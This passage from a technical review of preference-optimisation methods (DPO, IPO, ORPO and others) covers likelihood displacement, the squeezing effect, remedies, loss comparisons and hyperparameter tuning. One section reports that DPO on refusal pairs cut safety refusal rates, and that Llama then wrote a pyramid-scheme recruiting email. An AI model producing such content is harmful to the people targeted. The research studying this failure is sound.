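Each of these falls is the largest drop between any two training steps, so it can follow an earlier rise. After 100 steps, the probability of "Sure" was on average 0.86 higher than at the start of DPO, and the probability of Gemma-2B's "No" was 0.84 higher. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so neither case counts as displacement at that point.

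The clearest harmful case is OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" over "Never". After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average, and it was among the three biggest gainers in all eight retained runs. By step 25, the probability had shifted to other spellings of "no". IPO produced a similar temporary shift toward "Yes". A single pair can therefore push a model toward the opposite answer, though in these runs the effect didn't last.

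The experiment also shows that displacement does not require large datasets, long answers, limited model capacity or an SFT stage, the causes proposed in earlier papers. It occurred with one pair of one-token answers in a model with 8 billion parameters, and it also occurred when Razin and colleagues skipped SFT.

Training on more preference pairs can still make the preferred completion less probable. Hidden states for different prompts usually point in similar directions, so an update for one prompt also affects others. Suppose a second prompt has a pair that prefers C to some token D, and C is more probable than D under the first prompt. Training on that pair tends to lower the probability of A, the first prompt's preferred token, even if the two pairs don't contradict each other.

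### A similarity score for longer answers

For longer answers, the result also depends on the hidden states at every position. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred completion, and H_l the corresponding sum for the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

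A higher score means a greater risk of displacement. If H_w is (2, 0), a dispreferred completion with H_l = (3, 1) gives a score of 6 − 4 = 2, and one with H_l = (0, 3) gives 0 − 4 = −4. The exact formula for longer answers multiplies each inner product between hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. CHES replaces these coefficients with 1. This is a crude approximation, since only about 69% of the coefficients are positive.

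The CHES score still predicts displacement well. Razin and colleagues scored the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points between the lowest and highest scores, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher CHES scores always showed more displacement. Preferred completions gained probability in the low-scoring groups and lost a lot in the high-scoring ones. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, nor the similarity of the final hidden states predicted displacement.

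Length may explain some of this. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer dispreferred answer adds more positive terms and raises the score. One of the lowest-scoring pairs contains a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token reply with no recipe. To select training data, Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version of the score, which replaces the sums with averages.

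### A model trained to refuse that refused less

The most worrying result comes from an attempt to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, and had each model write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. If exactly one answer was a refusal, they labelled it as preferred. Otherwise, they used a reward model to choose the preferred answer. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

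Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Llama initially gave two polite refusals when asked to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to favour one refusal over a nearly identical one, much like preferring "No" over "Never". Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

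Razin and colleagues compared three remedies: adding an SFT term to the loss, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and replacing the data with "gold" pairs, each with one refusal and one non-refusal written by other models.

| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred answers, Gemma-2B-IT | Same, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
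| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering the data improved the refusal rate more than adding the SFT term did, even though the preferred answers still became much less probable. Filtering evidently changed where the lost probability went, presumably to other refusals. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself.

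Filtering kept only about 18 of 370 pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but it less easily explains a rise. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES would help with ordinary instruction data.

### When displacement is harmless

Displacement does no harm if the completions that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. A long answer can be worded in a huge number of nearly equivalent ways, and a model that shifts probability from one wording to others is no worse. DPO has produced many good chat models despite displacement, so Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following.

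Some loss of probability is also unavoidable when the completions are fresh samples from the reference model, because their average log-ratio equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Any change in the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of these completions, counting winners and losers together. The winners can still gain, as A does under the first policy in this section's first table, but if they gain on average, the losers must lose more.

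Few of the possible answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so when training lowers the probability of a correct solution, the lost probability will likely go to wrong ones. Several groups have found that DPO can lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and Razin and colleagues interpret those results as harmful displacement.

A developer can check directly which of the two cases applies by sampling from the model during training and reading its outputs. The loss, the margin and even the probability of the preferred completion don't distinguish them.

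### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) also tracked various responses that resembled the preferred or dispreferred answer, and found that none became more probable during DPO. They attribute this to a "squeezing effect", which results from lowering the probability of one outcome of a softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities.

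Suppose training pushes B down and doesn't push on A. A gradient step to reduce log π(B) lowers B's score by 1 − p_B and raises every other token's score by that token's own probability, so tokens that were already likely get the largest boost. The table shows one step of size 1 from two starting points, with independent scores.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After pushing B down | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
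| Start, with B already unlikely | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| After pushing B down | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.88 |

In the first case, nearly all the probability B loses goes to C. In the second, B starts with almost no probability, yet A falls from 0.20 to 0.12 and C rises. Ren and Sutherland prove that the most likely outcome other than the dispreferred one always gains probability. They also find that the squeeze is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when the dispreferred completion is unlikely. Over many steps, this could make a model repeat phrases that were already likely.

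Razin and colleagues object that this can't be the whole explanation. DPO also pushes A's score up, and if the scores are independent, the net effect is always to make A more probable. In the second case above, adding an equal push on A would raise its probability to 0.41. A's probability can fall only if the hidden state also moves, as in the two-dimensional example.

The objection is correct for one-token answers, the case where both groups can prove their results. It is less clear for longer answers, because after the two completions diverge, the upward and downward pushes act at different positions and needn't cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated for these answers. The two accounts are compatible. Squeezing explains why the gains tend to go to whatever the model already favoured, and shared hidden states explain why the upward push doesn't protect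 the preferred answer.

At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, so a dispreferred answer that the model would never write is pushed down as hard as a common mistake. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports this problem in models that handle images and text. It traces squeezing to these "easy negatives", for which the loss is small but the push on the dispreferred answer remains large and noisy. The paper attributes the problem to this unregulated push rather than to preference optimisation itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and defines a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update.

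### Giving the preferred completion more weight

The loss can also be changed to protect the preferred completion. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, offer a convenient way to compare such changes. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the two completions. Every loss built from those log-probabilities moves the parameters along g_w with some weight d_w and against g_l with some weight d_l. For a small step,

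change in log π(y_w) is proportional to d_w · |g_w|² − d_l · (g_w · g_l)

change in log π(y_l) is proportional to d_w · (g_w · g_l) − d_l · |g_l|²

The inner product g_w · g_l is usually positive because the two completions are similar. When it is positive, the part of the update that makes the dispreferred completion less probable also makes the preferred one less probable.

At the start of the two-dimensional example, |g_w|² is 0.53, |g_l|² is 4.33 and g_w · g_l is 1.43. DPO and IPO always give both completions equal weight. With both weights set to 1, A's log-probability falls at a rate of 0.9 and B's at a rate of 2.9. A's log-probability holds steady or rises only if A's weight is at least 1.43/0.53 = 2.70 times B's. Above 4.33/1.43 = 3.03 times, B's log-probability rises too. Chen, Wu and colleagues call the range between these limits the disentanglement band.

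The band is narrow here because the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. As the completions become more alike it shrinks toward nothing, so no choice of weights can do much for a pair of almost identical answers. (The section "How good the two completions must be, and how different" covers the choice of better pairs.)

**DPO-Positive**, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the preferred completion extra weight whenever its probability is below its starting value. Inside the logistic function, it replaces the margin with

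margin − λ · max(0, −log-ratio(y_w))

so the preferred completion has 1 + λ times the weight of the dispreferred one while it is below that level, and equal weight above it. The two policies with a margin of ln 6 no longer tie. With λ = 5 and β = 0.1, the loss stays at 0.608 if A doubles but rises to 0.780 if A halves, which is worse than the starting loss of 0.693. Razin and colleagues prove for a single pair that extra weight of this kind adds an upward push on the preferred completion. This supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the trained model gives better answers.

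An added SFT term has a similar effect but always applies, because it adds a constant λ to the weight of the preferred completion. In the refusal experiment, such a term reversed the fall in probability and stopped the decline in refusals. Of the remedies that change the loss, it has the most direct evidence. λ needed tuning, and the best value was ten times larger for Gemma-2B-IT than for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

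A fixed λ can also be too large. In the two-dimensional example with β = 0.1, the starting weight on B is 0.05, and λ must be between 0.085 and 0.101 to keep A's probability from falling and B's from rising. As the margin grows, the weight on B shrinks while λ stays the same, so the ratio can rise above its upper limit. Chen, Wu and colleagues saw this with CPO, which includes such a term. The ratio often reached or exceeded the limit, and both completions became more probable.

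Limiting the margin is a weaker remedy. Ren and Sutherland suggest that some DPO variants, such as SLiC, reduce squeezing by accident, because they limit the push against the dispreferred completion. But limiting the margin doesn't change the balance between the two pushes. Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with IPO, whose target limits the margin. The preferred answers' log-probability fell by 73.4 for Gemma-2B-IT and 65.9 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on average more than with DPO.

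### Suppressing the loser while preserving the winner

Some newer losses drop the shared margin and judge each completion separately. One of them, DIL-BCE, minimises

−log σ(log-ratio(y_w)) − log σ(−log-ratio(y_l))

DIL-BCE's weights are equal at the start, as in DPO, but then adjust independently. If the preferred completion's log-ratio has fallen to −0.5 and the dispreferred one's to −1.5, the weights are 0.62 and 0.18, a ratio of 3.4. The weight on the preferred completion therefore increases as soon as its probability starts to fall. In Chen, Wu and colleagues' runs with Mistral-7B, DIL-BCE stayed inside the band and mostly avoided the joint decline seen with DPO. However, separate terms don't guarantee this, since DDRO, another loss of this type, left the band on Pythia-2.8B.

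Reward calibration is a proposed correction that works with any of these losses. At each step it estimates the sizes of the two gradients and rescales the pushes so that the ratio of weights equals |g_l|/|g_w|, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the two-dimensional example this ratio is 2.86. DPO's push on A becomes 1.69 times as strong, and its push on B shrinks by the same factor. A then rises slightly while B falls. To save computation, the method uses only gradients from the output end of the network and smooths them over time. Training Mistral-7B took about 11.4 hours with calibration and 11 without.

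In most runs, calibration moved training toward the desired pattern, in which the dispreferred completion loses probability and the preferred one doesn't. Its effect on quality is less consistent. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics after training on UltraFeedback.

| | Mistral-7B, without calibration | Mistral-7B, with calibration | Qwen2.5-7B, without calibration | Qwen2.5-7B, with calibration |
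|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

(SimPO is a DPO variant that uses per-token averages and no reference model.)

The two large gains are both on Mistral-7B, for DPO and DDRO, and the DPO baseline for that model is suspect. Its scores match DDRO's to the second decimal place on three of the six benchmarks, and on two of those three they are at or near the level of guessing. But DDRO scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks, while DPO solved a normal 37.6% of the problems on one of them, GSM8K. A failed run or a faulty evaluation is a more likely explanation than ordinary displacement. The other changes in the table range from −0.05 to 1.33 points, and most are too small to distinguish from noise.

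The best evidence for a practical benefit comes from the smaller Pythia-2.8B. Calibration raised DPO's average on four benchmarks from 26.9 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on the amount of smoothing. When a language model judged open-ended answers, the calibrated DPO model won 70.6% of comparisons with the baseline. Calibrated DIL-BCE won 51.4%, but DIL-BCE already kept the two completions apart.

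## What separates the objectives when they are tuned alike

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats DPO, but they differ in models, data and tuning effort, so their results can't be combined into a ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight direct alignment algorithms under one protocol and tuned each one. DPO, IPO and ORPO performed about equally well. The clearest gap was between losses that compare the two completions in a pair and losses that score each completion separately.

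### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Every loss in the comparison scores each completion. DPO and IPO use the log-ratio as the score, and ORPO uses the log of the odds per token. The losses also differ in how they use the scores. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each completion, so it pushes the preferred score up and the dispreferred score down however far apart they already are.

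| | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | DPO, IPO, SimPO | APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO |
| Odds | ORPO | ASFT |

(The grouping is a little loose. SimPO has no reference model, and Cal-DPO adds a pointwise target for each completion to DPO's pairwise loss.)

ASFT is the simplest pointwise loss. Leaving out its imitation term, it is

−log P(y_w | x) − log(1 − P(y_l | x))

where P is the per-token average from the ORPO section. This is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with "yes" as the right answer for the preferred completion and "no" for the other.

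In the running example, two policies from the previous section, (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) and (0.10, 0.025, 0.875), have the same margin, so DPO and IPO each give them the same loss. DIL-BCE, a pointwise loss on log-ratios, is 0.69 for the first and 1.18 for the second, where A has only half its reference probability. Despite this added sensitivity, pointwise losses did worse or no better than pairwise ones in these experiments.

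### ORPO without its imitation term

ORPO and ASFT normally train a raw model in one stage. To compare them fairly with the other algorithms, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the imitation into a separate SFT stage and then trained on the preference term alone. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback's preferred answers for SFT so that the two-stage version had no extra data. The one-stage runs could take two passes over the data, which kept the training budgets similar.

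| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its imitation term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

(The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.)

The middle row matters most because it shows that adding an SFT stage did nothing for ORPO while the imitation term stayed in the loss. The gain came from dropping that term after SFT. In one-stage training, the best weight λ on the preference term was 1.0, the largest value tried, which also suggests that the imitation term made up too much of the loss.

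This seems to conflict with the refusal experiment in the previous section, where adding an SFT term stopped a model from becoming less safe. But that term's weight was tuned, and likelihood displacement usually does less harm in ordinary chat than it did in that experiment.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also gave ORPO a β, which multiplies the log of the odds ratio:

−log σ(β · log OR)

With β = 1 this is the original preference term. β controls how soon the push on a pair fades as the odds ratio grows, and a small β makes the push last longer. Unlike DPO's β, it doesn't hold the policy near a reference model. In a second setup, with SFT on the UltraChat conversations, tuning β added 3.46 points to ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score and 8.27 to ASFT's. On summarisation it raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4 points, to 87.2%, so a comparison at β = 1 would have greatly underestimated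 how well ASFT can summarise.

### Eight losses at their best settings

For the main comparison, every method started from an SFT model and made one pass over the preference pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues generally tried four learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, and at least six values of β per method. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for chat, the 3B model for Reddit summaries, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B for mathematics. All the experiments together took about 651 GPU-days. The table gives each method's best result.

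| | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 2.6% | 24.0% |
| DPO (pairwise) | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO (pairwise) | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
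| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA (pointwise) | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

The methods score about the same on summaries, where a pointwise loss scores highest. The 3B chat models are also close together. At 8B, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one on both benchmarks, by about five points on average. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight methods, and no other choice gives a larger lead over the remaining four. The same holds on MT-Bench, a third chat benchmark with a different AI judge.

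The order within the pairwise group means little. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but each score has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8. The lead also depends on a single run. Averaging each method's three best settings lowers ORPO to 25.7%, below DPO at 26.2%, SimPO at 27.0% and IPO at 27.1%. The gap between the groups remains after this averaging.

The chat scores all come from AI judges, which can share biases that switching judges would not reveal. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes models that scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval and were still "extremely yappy". The mathematics results are a useful check because a program can compare each answer with the correct one. The same grouping appears there at 14B, though the average gap is only 1.5 points.

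Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the ranking type matters most and the score is secondary. This fits the results for log-ratios against odds, but their extra experiments show that it doesn't hold for every score.

Replacing DPO's log-ratio with a score based on the inverse ratio, π_ref/π, while keeping the loss pairwise, lowered the 14B mathematics average from 32.8% to 28.4%. This 4.4-point drop is more than twice the largest gap between a pairwise and a pointwise loss in the table's mathematics column.

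### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to what they call prompt-specific bias, the average score of the completions to a prompt. Suppose the preferred completion scores 3 and the dispreferred one scores 1. With β = 1, a pairwise logistic loss is 0.13, the same as for scores of 1 and −1. A pointwise logistic loss is 1.36 for the first pair of scores and 0.63 for the second, so it trains the model to move the average toward zero as well as to rank the completions. They prove that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt never changes a pairwise loss but generally changes a pointwise one.

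They hypothesize that this extra work uses up capacity. A model with plenty of capacity for its task can remove the bias and still rank well, while a model with far too little does neither well under any loss. The ranking type should then matter only on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model.

They tested this with a small simulated network that scored pairs of answers. In one version of the data, half of the prompts had 0.9 added to the scores of both answers. Without that bias, all the losses ranked answers equally well. With it, results overlapped for a network with one hidden unit, pairwise losses did better with three, and the methods became similar again above four. Results from real models partly supported the hypothesis. At 8B, prompt-specific bias was higher after pairwise training, as predicted, but the 3B results were mixed.

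The simulation shows that the mechanism can produce such a gap, but not that it caused the one at 8B. There is also no independent measure of "intermediate" difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues match the 3B chat model to one hidden unit, the 8B chat model to three and summarisation to more than four, on the basis of how the results look. Averaging the four losses of each type on the 14B mathematics benchmarks gives a similar pattern:

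| | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 50.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.1% | 2.0% |

But a test can hide any difference, whatever its cause, when models solve nearly all or almost none of its problems. A better way to check the hypothesis would be to train a much larger model on the same UltraFeedback pairs. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should shrink again. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the pairwise advantage matters for models as large as the leading ones.

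### Published claims that one loss is best

Poor hyperparameter settings can hurt performance more than the choice among good losses does. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO, varying only the learning rate and β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. The best DPO model was only 176 points above the SFT model, and the worst fell below it. A new loss can therefore beat DPO by a wide margin in a paper just because the DPO baseline had bad settings.

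Some recent papers address the tuning itself. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's two parameters are hard to set, replaces them with one that can be computed from the data, and reports better results. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes β-DPO and ε-DPO, which adjust β during training. A loss that works without much tuning would be useful even if its best result were no better than DPO's.

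Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each, and found that none was significantly better on GSM8K. This is only limited evidence that the methods are equal, because the correction for multiple comparisons was so strict that even ORPO's 4.1-point lead wasn't significant. Li later found that a bug had made many runs with different random seeds identical, but SimPO still came last when he fixed the bug and repeated five of the methods.

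SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. The settings may well explain this. SimPO has a target margin γ as well as β, and Li used a ratio γ/β of 5, whereas SimPO's developers recommend about 0.5, according to Gorbatovski and colleagues. Yet with the same settings at 7B, SimPO came first, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Rankings from small models evidently don't carry over to larger ones. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a bigger comparison, of 17 algorithms over about 3,500 runs, but Li notes that it covered only one model scale.

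Zhao and colleagues did find differences when they split the DPO variants into seven components, four of which they judged helpful. Their combined method uses length normalisation, a modified reference policy and a weight that varies with the prompt. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 22.9% to 51.7%, but that gain is over the model before this training, not over DPO. These changes all stay within pairwise losses, so they don't conflict with the pairwise advantage, but they suggest that details of the score can matter. The two studies have conflicting results on the squared loss. Zhao and colleagues found DPO better than IPO after a parameter search, while IPO was slightly ahead in the 8B comparison above. Neither result justifies choosing between DPO and IPO on quality alone.

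### Choosing the settings

The best settings that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for the three main losses vary widely between tasks.

| | DPO: learning rate, β | IPO: learning rate, β | ORPO: learning rate, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 7 × 10⁻⁷, 0.05 | 10⁻⁶, 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 7 × 10⁻⁷, 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 10⁻⁶, 0.003 | 10⁻⁶, 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 0.5 |
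| Mistral 7B, chat | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 0.1 | 10⁻⁶, 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.005 |

DPO's original default of β = 0.1 was too high for every chat model here. Many of the best learning rates were at the edge of the range tested, so better ones may lie outside it.

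These values also help explain why DPO and IPO perform alike. Although their formulas look very different, at their best settings the two losses train on most pairs in nearly the same way. With β = 0.001, IPO's target margin is 500, compared with 5 at β = 0.1. In the 8B chat setup, a pair that reaches a margin of 50 keeps 93% of its starting weight in the gradient under DPO and 90% under IPO. At a margin of 200, it keeps 71% and 60%.

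A β that works for one loss is not a guide to the right β for another. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses β = 5 for most of its DPO models, which is very large compared with the values in the table above. But its version of DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, so the effective β for a 200-token answer is 0.025.

Settings also transfer poorly between models and datasets. When Mahadik and colleagues used the best settings for one preference dataset on another, they got the worst result in the shared grid at both 8B and 14B. The best learning rate generally fell as models grew, but not steadily enough to predict. Choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss also worked poorly, giving chat results that were, on average, 62% of the way from the best to the worst.

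Short trial runs on the actual model worked better. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. At 4B, choosing the top-ranked settings at that point gave the best final result, while copying the best settings from the 1.7B model gave the worst. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The trial outputs also need a reliable judge. Two AI judges ranked the settings almost identically from 1.7B upward, but disagreed at 0.6B.

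Gorbatovski and colleagues and *When Data is the Algorithm* both make one pass over the preference data, which is a reasonable default. SFT should come first, even for ORPO, but it doesn't need much data. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 conversations before applying each loss. Going from 3% to 5% more than doubled the final AlpacaEval 2 score, and with 5–10%, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score. No method that started from the raw model caught up. The team reused the settings tuned for the full SFT dataset, so separate tuning might have narrowed the gap for models with little or no SFT.

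## Why the same objectives work on many kinds of task and output

Researchers have used DPO to train chat models, mathematical reasoners and image generators, with almost the same formula each time. The formula carries over because nothing in it is specific to language. The settings and data preparation carry over much less well. There is also less evidence that training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

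### The argument for one loss everywhere

For each pair, the DPO and IPO losses depend on the log-probabilities of two outputs under two models, and the ORPO loss depends on their per-token averages under one model. In the running example, A, B and C could be three words, three chess moves or three amino acids. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, every loss has the same value in all three cases.

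It also assumes that the label can come from any source that can rank two outputs, such as a person, a test suite or a laboratory instrument. If both assumptions hold, the same algorithm can be used in a new domain with new preference pairs.

RLHF can use the same pairs, but it also needs a reward model that can read the domain's outputs. DPO doesn't, so anyone who has a generator with computable probabilities has everything except the data. (SFT is just as general, for the same reason.)

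Both premises can fail, because the output probabilities of some generators can't be computed and some judgements don't compare two outputs for the same prompt. Even when both hold, they guarantee only that the loss can be computed, not that the trained model will be better.

### One data format in a training library

In Hugging Face's TRL library, the DPO and ORPO trainers take preference datasets in the same format. According to the library's *Dataset formats and types*, such a dataset has a column for the prompt, one for the chosen completion and one for the rejected completion. In one example, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen completion is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". The introductory examples in the library's *DPO Trainer* and *ORPO Trainer* pages load the same copy of UltraFeedback.

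The DPO trainer's `loss_type` setting selects the loss. The default, "sigmoid", is DPO, and "ipo" is IPO. ORPO is not one of its options and has its own trainer, which the library classes as experimental.

Moving to another domain can take very little work. In the documentation's example, training on a public set of code pairs only requires renaming the columns, so that "input" becomes the prompt and "accepted" becomes the chosen completion. The developer adds a column of images for a model that reads images, or a column listing the tools for a model that uses tools.

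The DPO trainer, however, supports only causal language models, which write one token after another. It can therefore train a model that answers questions about a photograph, but not a diffusion model that generates photographs. The library also has a separate data type for outputs that are individually labelled good or bad, with no second output for the same prompt, and it provides no way to convert this type into pairs.

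The defaults also suit some domains better than others. The trainer cuts sequences to 1,024 tokens and keeps the start. If two long solutions to a mathematics problem differ only near the end, the cut can remove the step that made one of them wrong. For models that take images as input, Hugging Face recommends turning the limit off, because cutting can remove image tokens and cause errors.

A developer can switch the trainer from DPO to IPO by changing one setting, but still has to find good values for other settings. β stays at its default of 0.1 unless the developer changes it, and that is well above the best values Gorbatovski and colleagues found for IPO. The trainer also makes three passes over the data by default, whereas they made one.

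Some domains also need a different mixture of losses. The documentation gives the weights for mixed preference optimization, a method designed for reasoning over text and images. The method combines DPO (weight 0.8), a loss that classifies each completion separately (weight 0.2), and SFT (weight 1).

### Answers that a program can check

The same objectives work for mathematics. A developer samples several solutions to each problem, compares their final answers with the correct one, and pairs a right solution with a wrong one. The probability of a solution is still the product of its token probabilities, so the loss needs no change. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, DPO, IPO and ORPO each raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by more than eight points.

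The number of pairs depends on how hard the problems are for the model. If the model solves a problem half the time, there is a 99% chance that eight attempts include at least one right and one wrong solution. That chance falls to 34% if it solves the problem 95% of the time, and to 8% if it solves it 1% of the time. A dataset built this way therefore contains few problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

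A right answer is always preferred to a wrong one, so these preferences are unanimous, which is the case where Azar and colleagues worried about DPO. IPO finished half a point behind DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, even though one might expect it to have a clear advantage here. This suggests that the problem matters little when training stops after one pass.

The information a label leaves out may matter more. A check of the final answer can't distinguish a sound solution from one that reaches the right number by luck, and it can't rank two correct solutions. For code, a developer can label a program that passes a set of tests as preferred over one that fails, but that label is only as reliable as the tests.

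### Fewer unnecessary tool calls

A preference can also concern how a model reaches its answer. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) studied language models that can run Python code while solving mathematics problems. Many of these models run code when they don't need it. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved more than 90% of the time without tools. Access to tools often lowered accuracy on easy problems.

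To build the pairs, Zeng and colleagues generated 1,024 attempts at each problem in the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. In each pair, the preferred attempt was correct and made few tool calls, such as none or one, while the other attempt at the same problem made many. A program can make this judgement by counting the calls. The team then used ordinary DPO on the pairs.

Each attempt includes the interpreter's replies, which the model didn't choose. In the RLHF derivation, the probabilities of these replies are the same under the policy and the reference model, so those probabilities cancel. But a language model assigns its own probabilities to any text it reads, including the replies. A developer should therefore leave the replies out when computing the attempt's likelihood, or training will also adjust how well the model predicts them.

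On a mixed test set, tool calls per problem fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, which had already been trained by reinforcement learning with tools. Accuracy rose by 1% and 3% respectively. The table gives accuracy and average tool calls for each benchmark. AIME is a much harder competition.

| | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1%, 2.2 calls | 43.3%, 1.9 calls | 26.7%, 1.2 calls |
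| Qwen3-8B after DPO | 89.6%, 1.6 calls | 33.3%, 1.4 calls | 33.3%, 1.5 calls |
| ReTool-32B | 87.3%, 2.5 calls | 50.0%, 3.1 calls | 36.7%, 3.1 calls |
| ReTool-32B after DPO | 94.2%, 0.5 calls | 53.3%, 1.2 calls | 43.3%, 2.5 calls |

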